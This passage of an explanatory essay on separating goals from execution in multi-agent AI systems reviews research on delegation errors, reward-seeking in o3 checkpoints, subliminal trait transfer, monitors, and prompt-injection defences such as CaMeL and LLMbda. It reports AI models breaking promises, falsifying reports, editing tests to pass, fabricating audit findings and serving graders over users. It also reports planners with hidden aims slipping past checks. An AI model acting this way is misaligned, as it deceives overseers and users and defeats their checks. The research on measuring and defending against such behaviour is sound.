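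Orchestrators caused part of the trouble by adding details. When GPT-5 had to delegate questions about older books, it specified the medium in up to 98 percent of its tasks, for instance by calling a book a novel when the user had given only the title. About 93 percent of those additions were correct. For books that came out after its training data ended, GPT-5 was guessing, and only 4 to 6 percent of the media it specified were correct.

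One request included *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 prompted its executor for the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name, and the executor correctly returned 2015. The executor worked properly on the goal it received, but GPT-5's prompt had already changed that goal.

*The Calamity Club* is another 2026 novel, but GPT-5 sent the executor a question about a film. Evidence of the novel appeared three times in the executor's search results, but the executor guessed 1913, and GPT-5 gave that as its final answer. When GPT-5 worked as a single agent, it also guessed the medium in its searches for recent books, and it was right 63 percent of the time. It had a better chance of recovering from a bad guess because the user's request and the earlier search results were still in its context.

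Information can also be lost on the way back from executor to orchestrator. On items where a website refused access, single agents still got about 73 percent right, compared with 54 percent under forced delegation and 52 percent under optional delegation. An orchestrator that never learns about the refusal may send the next executor to the same blocked page. When Stojanovska and colleagues told executors to report such failures, GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates under forced delegation rose from 35 to 44 percent, still far below the 89 percent it reached as a single agent. The same instruction lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 73 to 64 percent.

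Forbidding orchestrators to add anything might not help either. In one case, an orchestrator added that Kristen Ashley wrote *Sebring*, which helped the executor find the right book. Added details are useful when the orchestrator knows the subject, but orchestrators also add them when they don't.

These were small sets of independent questions, with only twenty requests about recent books, and the orchestrator and executor were always the same model. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may write better tasks. The Qwen3 model did better with forced delegation than alone in six of eight conditions. The average loss is therefore a poor guide to any particular stack, but in the song and film examples the goal clearly changed when it was passed on in writing.

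### An executor that follows bad directions

An executor with knowledge that its instructions lack could in principle correct them. *BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent this. Its purpose is to simulate students who make beginners' mistakes, for research on teaching. Language models are bad at this because they tend to write correct code even when prompted to act as novices. On one exercise, a program that simulates moving particles, an ordinary prompted model solved the problem in every run and took about six steps.

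BEAGLE simulates a student with two model calls. A Strategist writes a goal, a state of mind and a directive, and an Executor then writes the code. The Executor receives the previous code and, in most stages, the error messages, so it often has the information it needs to find a better fix. Wang and colleagues report that it still follows flawed directives because its task is to carry out a plan, not to diagnose the problem.

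The evidence comes from comparing the full system with a version that merges the two roles into one call. Errors of the same type came back later in a run at a rate of 86.2 percent in the full system and 65.3 percent in the merged version, since a model that plans and writes at once silently corrects more of its own mistakes.

This measures repeated errors, which are only an indirect sign of obedience. Even the merged version repeated errors far more often than the ordinary prompted model, which had a rate of 7.8 percent and lacked BEAGLE's other parts. Those parts hide error messages while the simulated student is working impulsively, and tell the model to treat some concepts as if they didn't exist. They probably account for most of the effect, and the split for about 21 points of it. The comparison covers 50 runs per version on one exercise with one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Wang and colleagues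 also found that the strongest models they tried kept some of their bias towards correct answers.

The Executor isn't neutral, because its tendency to write correct code is an aim that doesn't come from the directive. The split weakened that aim's influence on the code but didn't change the weights.

If the main model's note gives the wrong travel date, a perfectly neutral booking worker buys the wrong ticket. A worker that compares the date with the traveller's calendar would catch the mistake, but it would then be acting on information from outside its note. A designer who wants both faithful execution and an independent check has to decide which mistakes the worker may correct and give it the information it needs to correct them.

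### A grader as the source of the goal

One learned model can direct another, the executor, by giving it written instructions, which leave its weights unchanged, or by grading its outputs during training, which changes the weights. To train a grader for a goal such as helpful answers, developers collect examples of people's judgments and train a model to reproduce them. They then train the executor to score well with that model. In this training, the goal affects the executor only as far as the grader's scores capture it.

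In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour, and found that the auditor's aim changed with the way it was graded. Their first grader scored how concerning the auditor's findings were, and a second gave a pass or fail on models with a known hidden behaviour. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and they also trained the auditor on models with nothing to find. Trained this way, a small Claude model, Haiku 4.5, matched the much larger Opus 4.6 on their overall measure and rarely raised false alarms.

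The failure in that case was visible, but failures are harder to notice when the grader is nearly right. Suppose the travel company wants quiet hotels, and its grader reads only the booking worker's summary. One worker looks for quiet hotels and describes them truthfully, while another looks for whatever the grader will score as quiet. As long as hotel listings are accurate, the two workers book the same hotels, write the same summaries and receive the same scores. Then a cheaper hotel advertises quiet rooms, but its reviews mention a building site next door. The first worker avoids it. The second books it, leaves the building site out of the summary and gets the higher score.

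An executor that predicts its grader's judgments perfectly, without needing extra resources, never scores lower than one that pursues the intended goal. The two score the same when the grader's judgment matches that goal, but the grader's judgment still determines the score when it doesn't. More training examples don't help unless someone also improves the grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), written by the study's supervisor, distinguishes this from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. The racing boat that circled in a lagoon was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of a grader. A coding model that decides not to fake a test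 result because a grader would probably catch it is seeking reward without hacking it, but it looks honest to a person who sees only the code.

### Giving copies of one model opposite beliefs

The simplest test for reward-seeking is to tell a model what its grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes. This can fail because a capable model may not believe the statement, or may recognise the test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. Højmark and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a prompt describing a conflict between grader and users. In one transcript, the model treated the prompt as a test and wrote code in the style that users preferred.

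They decided to change the models' beliefs by further training. A language model wrote thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, about a fictional world in which the grader rewards a particular thing. The model under study then trained on these documents the way language models first learn from text. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond, because the model might otherwise copy the behaviour it had read about.

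An early version of the method, which gave each model documents about only one authority, failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After it learned from the documents that EU law required a certain coding style, it reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it adopted the style even though it was not trying to serve EU law.

The final method therefore puts two authorities in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of programs that contain a comprehension, the measure is

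Δ = logit R(first copy) − logit R(second copy)

where logit stands for the log-odds, as in the guardrail for Scientist AI. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 40 percent, Δ is about 1.8, so the model leans towards the grader. A negative Δ would mean that it leans towards users. Højmark and colleagues also used two other matters of style, the choice of quotation marks and the way a program handles errors. Nobody has a strong reason to prefer either option in these cases, so a shift is easier to attribute to the model's beliefs about the authorities.

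Before relying on the method, the researchers tested it on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It mostly identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the researchers think their training only partly overcame this.

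### The o3 checkpoints

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. This run used rewards to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three matters of style, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks.

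The average gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps between those other authorities changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, one would expect all the gaps to widen. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

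The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its coding task. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

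| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2. The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it trained on any of the documents, so reading that the grader rewards finishing the task did little to make it less honest. The opposite belief had a much larger effect, making it keep its promise in 91 percent of cases. A tester who saw only that copy might conclude that the model values honesty.

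In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then worked out that the grader's tests would fail if it admitted it couldn't finish, so it made the promise and broke it. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is. The late checkpoint again showed a large gap in a second test, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed.

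The late checkpoint was easy to redirect through its beliefs about the grader, a channel nobody had designed for that purpose. Both copies received the same task and made the same promise, and only those beliefs differed. This violates the condition that an objective-setter should affect the executor only through the goal it sends. It also means a model can pick up a goal by accident. In another transcript the researchers selected, a model found a hidden grading file in its workspace and added unrelated code because the file checked for it. Text from untrusted sources can enter a model's instructions in a similar way, although that problem doesn't depend on training by reward.

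Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that they hadn't trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 for passing coding tests, and both had learned to edit the tests. On short Python tasks, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the altered version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had probably learned something broader than how to edit them.

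The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. Training on the documents might also have changed more than the intended beliefs. The method can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it so that developers won't change some other goal. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't have the intended effect on it.

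*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt, made as part of a training course, to reproduce the reward-seeking effect in Olmo 3. Olmo 3's developers have published checkpoints from before and after training with automatically checked rewards, so outsiders can compare them. The effect did not appear. This is a good reason not to assume that every training run with rewards produces reward-seeking, but it doesn't contradict the measurements on o3.

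Ruthenis had argued, without experiments, that varied training pushes a system towards pursuing its score. The o3 results are consistent with such a pressure. But they are far from showing that a single fixed goal controls everything else, because they measure which of two authorities has more influence in particular coding tasks.

### Why varied training may favour serving the grader

Most tricks that earn reward work only in certain tasks, but working out what the grader rewards could help in nearly every task. A simple calculation shows why this matters when the total amount of training is fixed.

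Suppose each update strengthens a habit in proportion to the extra reward that habit earns on the current task. A trick for filling in hotel forms earns 0.5 extra points on hotel tasks and nothing elsewhere. Thinking about the grader earns 0.1 extra points on every task. After 100 updates on hotel tasks alone, the trick has gained 50 units of strength and thinking about the grader has gained 10. If the 100 updates are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, the trick gains 5 units and thinking about the grader still gains 10.

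The post *Physics of RL* studies this idea in a mathematical toy model. In that model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety can make it dominant even if it was very rare at first. The boundary between the two outcomes is almost a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales, which means that the variety needed follows a power law:

n ≈ c · p^(−k)

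Here n is the amount of variety, p is the initial probability of reward-seeking reasoning, and c and k are constants. If k were one half, for example, it would take only ten times as much variety to compensate for reward-seeking reasoning being a hundred times rarer at the start.

A reader of *Physics of RL* fairly objected that arithmetic also works across many environments and isn't reward-seeking. Training on varied environments favours any general ability, including ones that developers want, so the argument that it favours reward-seeking needs the further premise that thinking about the grader gets more reward than thinking carefully about the task itself. How much more depends on how often the grader's score doesn't match how well the task was done.

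Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such pressures. It describes quantitatively which pressures make a trait more or less common during training by reward. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, have checked it on several training setups. Measurements of this kind could eventually replace invented numbers like those in the hotel calculation.

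One reply to Ruthenis was that the argument about variety could also apply to a model that has a hidden long-term goal and scores well in the meantime to protect it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that this model and one that simply seeks a high score both have a single goal that applies everywhere, so training may reinforce it in more circumstances. But the model with a hidden goal also needs to keep checking whether a high score still serves that goal. If the answer is always yes during training, the check never changes what the model does and might disappear, leaving a model that simply seeks a high score. This is a conjecture about what training does to reasoning that has no effect on behavior, and the o3 experiment can't test it.

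Training an executor on many different goals has mixed effects. Grimm and colleagues' result on world models implies that such training can force a model to keep information that a single goal would let it discard, which makes the executor easier to redirect. If the toy model is right, the variety of goals also strengthens the executor's incentive to attend to its grader.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

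Models can also acquire traits from one another that nobody has put into a note or a score. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a fondness for owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything except numbers, then trained a "student" model on the lists. Asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from about 12 percent before the training. Both models were copies of GPT-4.1 nano.

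One teacher passed on a worse trait in the same way. It had learned to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. A student trained on the filtered lists still gave harmful answers to about 10 percent of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students of ordinary teachers.

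The effect generally failed to appear when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. In a simplified version, both models start with weights θ₀, and the teacher has since moved a small distance ε in the direction d, so its weights are θ₀ + εd. The student now takes a small step to bring its output on some input x closer to the teacher's. If J is the table of how much each output for x changes with each weight, the student's step is approximately in the direction

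JᵀJd

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

d · JᵀJd = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever x is about. If training the teacher to prefer owls moved its weights in direction d, a student trained to imitate its number lists tends to move partly in that direction too. This happens because both models start from the same weights. In a different base model, the weight at the same position has a different function, so direction d has no particular connection with owls.

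The proof covers very small steps, but real training takes many larger ones. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) reproduced the transfer and traced most of it to a few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different text. It also found that paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress the transfer.

A stack with frozen weights shouldn't have this problem. When Cloud and colleagues put the number lists in a model's prompt without training on them, the trait did not pass on. So the trip system's booking worker wouldn't pick up a preference for a hotel chain this way just by reading the main model's notes. Unlike covert coordination between agents, the effect doesn't require the models to signal to each other on purpose.

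The risk arises when a company trains a cheaper worker on the outputs of its main model, a common way to make small models more capable. Suppose the main model favours one hotel chain and the worker starts from the same base model. Even if the engineers deleted every mention of the chain from the training data, the worker could still pick up some of the preference. They could reduce this risk by starting the worker from an unrelated base model, but the worker would still learn a preference that is plain in the data, such as a long run of bookings at one chain.

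## What can be enforced from outside the models

Engineers can't always find out what a booking worker learned in training, but they control which of its outputs take effect. The wrapper can block a payment, withhold a file or cancel a task, whatever the worker's aims. How far engineers can keep goals separate from execution this way depends on the kind of rule they want to enforce. Security researchers worked out the main distinction between kinds of rules long before language models existed.

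### Rules that a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors, which are programs that watch another program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most protection in operating systems work this way. A monitor has a record of the program's steps so far, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done with other inputs.

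Schneider showed that any rule such a monitor can enforce has to meet three conditions. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, nothing that happens later can undo a violation, and every violation must become apparent after a finite number of steps. Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties, and they all have the form "this bad thing never happens".

"Never pay before the user approves" is a safety property. Its monitor needs only two states, one for before the user approves and one for after, and it blocks any payment in the first. "The user eventually gets an itinerary" isn't a safety property, because the itinerary might still arrive however long the user has waited. "The user gets an itinerary within ten minutes" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it, because stopping the worker before the deadline doesn't produce an itinerary.

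Two monitors that run side by side enforce both of their rules, so an engineer can add a spending limit without weakening the approval rule. Blocking more runs than necessary never breaks a safety property, but a monitor that blocks every run is useless.

### Rules that compare runs

Noninterference is a different kind of rule. Suppose the booking worker has access to the main model's private file and books a hotel near the Gare de Lyon. That run alone doesn't show whether the file affected the booking, because we would also need to know what the worker would have booked with the same note and a different file.

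*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced a general theory of such rules. An ordinary rule is a set P of acceptable runs. A system whose possible runs form the set T obeys the rule if T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty is a set H of acceptable sets of runs, and the system obeys it if T ∈ H. For example, a limit on the average response time over all runs is a hyperproperty, because one slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast.

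Clarkson and Schneider also give an example of how fragile these rules can be. A system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it obeys the rule that they mustn't depend on the secret. If a programmer narrows the system so that it always outputs the secret, it breaks the rule, even though the original system could have produced each of the same outputs. Something similar could happen to a worker that picks at random among three equally suitable hotels. Further training might make it pick according to the private file, though each booking would still look normal.

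One way around the problem is to enforce a stricter rule that a monitor can check, such as "the worker never opens the file". This rule is a safety property, and if the worker has no other access to the file's contents, obeying it ensures that the file can't affect the worker's choice. Schneider noted that monitors claimed to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter rule of this kind. The stricter rule also forbids harmless runs, such as one in which the worker opens the file and ignores it. The other way is to build noninterference into the system and prove that it holds for all possible runs.

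Separate roles is the only one of the four properties of separation that monitors can mostly enforce. The wrapper can stop the main model from making reservations and stop the worker from booking a city that isn't in its note. A single goal channel is a case of noninterference, so engineers have to build it into the system or settle for a stricter rule.

A monitor can't enforce retargetability, which depends on how the worker's plan compares with the best one it could have found. That best plan may not appear in the run. A monitor could reject a poor plan, but this wouldn't enable the worker to find a better one. A monitor can't enforce neutrality either, because a worker that breaks a tie in favour of its preferred chain does nothing wrong on any single occasion.

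### Limits on actions

Control engineers often have to rely on controllers that they can't fully verify. In runtime assurance, they pair the complex controller with a simple backup that they can verify. A switch leaves the complex controller in charge only as long as the backup could still keep the system safe. A shield checks each action that a learned controller proposes and replaces it if it would lead to a state from which an accident is unavoidable.

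Suppose a learned controller is driving a delivery van towards a parked lorry. At speed v and with braking deceleration b, the van needs v²/2b metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, with b equal to 5, this is 40 metres. The shield checks ten times a second, and at this speed the van travels 2 metres between checks. When the lorry is 45 metres away, waiting for the next check would leave 43 metres, so the shield doesn't intervene. At 41 metres, waiting would leave only 39, so the shield brakes immediately, regardless of why the controller failed to slow down.

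The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model of the van. On a wet road, b might be 3 and the van would need 67 metres to stop, so a shield that still used b = 5 would brake too late.

*Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to teams of robots. A language model plans the mission by assigning skills to robots, but it has no connection to the motors. Only an ordinary program, the Robot Orchestrator, can start a movement. Before each step, it checks that the robot has the skill, that the details are valid, that the step comes next in the agreed workflow and that the robot is in a suitable state. It also checks that any value the step needs from another robot has arrived. In one simulated mission, a drone looks for an injured person and a rover then drives to the position the drone reports. That position isn't known when the model writes the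 plan, so the model couldn't check it in advance, however much information the prompt contained.

The experiment tested what the planner was told separately from what the software enforced. It used the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, in 20 scenarios, eight of which contained a fault. Giving the planner a list of skills and the limits of the operating area raised the share of steps that matched real skills with valid details from 51 to 96 percent. Even with all the rules in the prompt, 23 percent of steps were invalid and still went to the robots. All eight faults got through, and six made robots move. With the same prompt and the software's checks switched on, no invalid step reached the robots.

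In a second set of tests, Liu and colleagues ran identical plans for a humanoid and a four-legged robot, with and without the checks. The checks reduced false dispatches from 9 of 35 steps to none. Because the plans were identical, the improvement can't have come from better planning. The samples are small, but the blocking comes from fixed code, so it doesn't depend on the planner behaving as it did in the tests.

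One request was to carry a red cube to a rooftop helipad that the system had no record of. A planner without the list of skills invented a skill. The planner with the most information replaced the helipad with a real location, such as the drop-off point, which is a harder mistake to catch because every part of the step is valid. The Orchestrator rejected this step under a rule that the plan can't change a destination the user has named. This comes close to checking the goal itself, but it works only because a program can compare a name like "rooftop helipad", which it can't do in the same way with "somewhere quiet".

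### Limits on information

Limits on actions don't help much when a permitted action serves the wrong person's purpose. The booking worker has to be able to pay hotels, and text on a web page might influence which hotel it pays. Security researchers call it prompt injection when a model follows instructions in text that it was only supposed to read.

Simon Willison proposed a defence in 2023 that splits the work between two models. A planner receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never any untrusted text. A reader receives the untrusted text, but it has no tools and can only return values. In the trip system, the planner might write a short program that searches for hotels in Paris, asks the reader which ones are quiet, and reserves the cheapest. The planner writes the program before any results arrive, so a hotel's listing can't add a step to it, though the listing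 can affect the reader's answer and therefore which hotel is reserved.

CaMeL, a system of this type, also tracks which values come from untrusted sources. Garby, Gordon and Sands found in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026) that this tracking misses some indirect dependencies. They developed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which they proved that the tracking misses no dependencies.

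In LLMbda, values and conversations with a model can have labels such as "untrusted" or "secret", and anything computed from a labelled value inherits its label. Once a program puts untrusted text into a conversation, all the model's later replies in that conversation count as untrusted, including any code. The program can keep the untrusted label off the main conversation by opening a side conversation for the text and discarding that conversation afterwards. One model can therefore serve as both planner and reader, because the separation is between conversations rather than models.

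The central theorem is a form of noninterference. Take two inputs that differ only in their untrusted parts, and consider only the results that aren't labelled untrusted. Because models reply partly at random, each input leads to a range of such results with probabilities μ(q) and ν(q) for each result q. These may add up to less than 1, since some runs never finish or stop when they break a rule. The theorem guarantees that there is a third set of probabilities ω, also adding up to at most 1, for which

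μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q

If every run finishes, μ and ν each add up to 1, so both must equal ω. The untrusted text has then made no difference at all to the trusted results. If some runs don't finish, with probabilities d₁ and d₂ for the two inputs, the difference is still limited:

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

For example, if 2 percent of runs fail to finish with one hotel listing and 4 percent with another, the two sets of probabilities can differ by at most 3 percentage points.

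The proof derives ω from a hypothetical interpreter that skips every computation on untrusted data and continues. This interpreter finishes at least as often as the real one, and it behaves the same on both inputs because it never uses the parts that differ. Garby and colleagues checked the proof by computer in Lean, and the interpreter they verified is the same program that calls the model.

The theorem holds whatever the model's aims are, because it treats the model as an arbitrary probability distribution over possible replies, given the conversation so far. But it applies only if data is labeled correctly where it enters the system and the model can't draw on hidden memory outside the conversation.

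Full noninterference would rule out many useful tasks. If a user wants to pay a friend whose bank details are on a website, untrusted data has to reach the payment. LLMbda therefore has a command, "endorse", that marks a value as trusted. A program might endorse the reader's judgment that a hotel is quiet, average or noisy. With three possible answers, at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of untrusted influence get through. A second theorem shows that endorsing a value can't weaken the protection of secrets.

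Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda on 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, it succeeded in 75 percent of runs, compared with 67 percent for CaMeL without its policy checks and 38 percent with them. The margins of error are wide, around 20 points either way. Across three models, the agent resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attempted injections. Both failures occurred with GPT-5.2, in a version that let the model's own code endorse values.

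Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, replaces noninterference with a less strict standard. An assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the user's free times violates noninterference because it sends private data to strangers, even though that is its job. Dongol compares the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if it leaks nothing that the imaginary one doesn't.

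One way to achieve this is to take away every tool that an injected instruction could use, permanently, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol proves that this works for every plan, provided that each injection triggers only one call, when the model obeys is fixed in advance, and outsiders can't observe the timing of individual steps. In the trip system, the booking worker would lose its email tool on opening a hotel's web page, so it couldn't then email the hotel about a late arrival. This loss doesn't count under the standard, because the imaginary agent loses the tool too.

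### Secure agents in an insecure hierarchy

Most of the agents in the trip system take their instructions from another model. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a hierarchy is secure if every agent in it uses CaMeL's two-model split. They studied trees of agents in which a parent calls a child as it would call a tool, and the child treats the parent as its user. They wanted control-flow integrity, which an agent has if its tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information.

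Their result, from October 2026, is that a tree of two or more agents lacks this property if any of its tools returns untrusted data, even if every agent has the property individually. The proof assumes that the agents are reasonably flexible:

1. For any tool an agent has, some instruction makes the agent use it and report the result.
2. For any two of its tools, which may be the same one, some instruction makes the agent use the first and then put the result into its request to the second. Child agents count as tools here.

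These are mild assumptions, because an agent without this flexibility couldn't do much. Suppose agent A has a tool that returns untrusted data. If A has a child, some instruction makes A use the tool and write the result into the child's instructions. The child trusts its instructions, so its plan now depends on untrusted data. If A has no child, it must have a parent. Some instruction makes the parent ask A for the tool's result and then call A again with instructions that contain it, so A's plan now depends on untrusted data. In both cases, the tree as a whole has lost control-flow integrity.

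In the trip system, the search worker might return a hotel's description, which the main model's program then pastes into the booking worker's note. The main model's planner never reads the description, and no agent breaks its own rule. But the booking worker's guarantee holds only if its note is trustworthy, and the main model's guarantee doesn't ensure that. Schneider's monitors avoid this problem because they all check the same steps, whereas each of these agents has its own boundary between trusted and untrusted text. The result means only that some possible request breaks the property, not that every request is unsafe.

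The fix is to give each call two channels. One carries an instruction in ordinary language, which the child's planner reads. The other carries data, which the child's program can use when it runs but its planner can't read. The software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels when it is passed on. The instruction in the main model's note would then be to reserve "the hotel in the attached variable" from 25 to 30 November, and the worker's planner would write its program without access to the hotel's name. Replacing each call with the child's plan gives one plan for the whole system that depends only on trusted information.

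Untrusted data can still determine which branch of that plan runs. For example, if the plan is to book a room or, failing that, search the next district, the outcome depends on the hotel's answer. Control-flow integrity allows this, but the noninterference that Garby and colleagues prove does not. The repair also covers only agents arranged in a tree, not those that share a memory or message one another freely. The current software has inherited CaMeL's gaps in tracking.

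Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect on task success using 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four specialised agents answer questions about industrial equipment. Protecting the agents individually lowered success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The repair lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the strongest two.

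Most of the loss in performance therefore comes from planning before seeing any data. Many tasks failed because a result required a step that the planner hadn't anticipated. In others, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and its parent agent's program continued anyway, which could leave a traveller with a hotel for the wrong week.

On a separate injection benchmark, attacks succeeded on average 12.9 percent of the time without protection, 0.2 percent with individual protection and zero percent with the repair. The success rate against GPT-5.5 was zero even without protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may be due more to the benchmark's attacks than to the model.

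### A planner with an aim of its own

Suppose the trip system has all these protections, but training has left its planner with a preference for one hotel chain. The user asks for a quiet hotel in Paris. The planner writes a program that finds hotels with a loyalty scheme, uses the reader to pick out the quiet ones, and reserves the cheapest. The chain has more hotels with loyalty schemes than any other chain in Paris, so it usually gets the booking.

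Every tool call follows the plan, the price is under 900 euros, and the user approves the payment. No untrusted text has affected the plan, so the noninterference theorem holds. Because it would hold for any planner, the theorem is a strong result about injections but provides no evidence about the planner's goal. Dongol explicitly leaves the planner's correctness out of scope.

The protections limit how much a hidden aim can achieve. The worker with a small private preference became a serious problem only when it could move a company's whole travel account to its favourite hotel chain. If the wrapper gives the worker no access to the account's settings, the preference remains but can only affect which hotels it chooses.

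The two-model split also produces a program that a person can read before it runs. A careful person might ask why the program mentions loyalty schemes. But the planner could have used a filter that sounds more relevant, and the reader model could share the planner's preference for the chain and describe its hotels as quieter than they are.

### Checks on meaning

In *Structural Enforcement of Goal Integrity in AI Agents via Separation-of-Powers Architecture*, Xiang (2026) tries to bring the goal itself under outside control. The design, PEA, has separate layers for policy, execution and authorization. The policy layer uses a language model, which the design treats as untrusted, to interpret the user's request. No action can run without a signed token from the authorization layer. Each token can be used only once and expires within five minutes.

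The model first declares what type of task it is performing, such as booking a hotel. A human-written table lists the capabilities each type of task needs, and the system rejects requests for any others. A cryptographic code then ties the declared intent to the user's original words. A separate trained model scores how similar the intent is to those words, and the system rejects any intent that scores below a threshold. Before anything reaches the user, another language model scores whether the output serves the task.

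The table and the cryptographic code are ordinary software, but neither can verify that the goal is right. The model's own declaration determines which row of the table applies, and the code proves only which request an intent is attached to. The similarity model and the second language model check whether the intent matches the request, so the design still relies on learned models to protect the goal. GRACE has a similar weakness if it uses a trained model to translate messages for its explicit rules.

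PEA's theorem on goal integrity assumes that the policy model doesn't construct a false justification that passes the similarity threshold while pursuing a different goal. This assumption excludes the most worrying case, a capable planner with a hidden objective. Xiang acknowledges this limitation and distinguishes between tracing an action to a request and showing that the action's goal is correct.

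In tests, none of 10,000 hostile inputs led to an unauthorized action. The similarity check reduced the attackers' success rate from 41.2 to 3.9 percent on 5,000 tasks designed to produce intents that resembled the request but had another purpose. When the testers supplied false justifications, 6.9 percent got past the checks. A stricter threshold would catch more of them but also reject more honest tasks, and the tested threshold already rejected 4.8 percent of those.

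A preference for a hotel chain would be harder to catch than these cases. Booking one of the chain's quiet hotels in Paris matches the user's request as closely as booking any other quiet hotel there, so no threshold can separate the two.

A learned judge can still be useful behind fixed limits, because any action it wrongly accepts must stay within them. Xiang's tests support this ordering. Attacks succeeded 34.8 percent of the time without the fixed rules that can veto any action, compared with 21.3 percent without the similarity check.

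The fixed limits also need reliable information. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) argues that a gate is independent of an agent only if other components confirm the facts the gate relies on, or if the gate collects them itself. In the trip system, the gate should get the price from the payment service, not the booking worker. The same design denies agents write access to the rules, which excludes wrappers that models rewrite for themselves. Independent confirmation has limits, though, because no other component can confirm what the user meant by "quiet".

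### Whether a safe checker could replace the planner

A more basic objection to adding a safety module to a working AI is that if the module were safe, engineers could put it in charge and do without the rest of the AI. On this view, a module that can reliably judge any plan already contains everything that was hard to build.

The reply is that being safe doesn't require being able to do the task. As Dongol points out, a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure by the relative standard. The van's shield can prevent a collision with the lorry without being able to deliver a parcel, just as a small program can check a mathematical proof that it could never have found.

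Engineers could not turn a checker into a planner by having it try plans until one passes. There are far too many possible plans to try, and most would be harmless but useless, so the checker would need to recognise useful plans as well as safe ones.

This reply works for rules stated in advance, such as a spending limit or a ban on sending private data. The objection is much stronger for a module that has to decide whether a plan serves people's real interests. To judge a proposal to reorganise a company's travel, the module would need to understand the company and its employees about as well as the planner does. It would probably have to be a large trained model itself, and engineers would then have the same doubts about its goals as about the planner's.

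## What behaviour alone can show about an agent's goals

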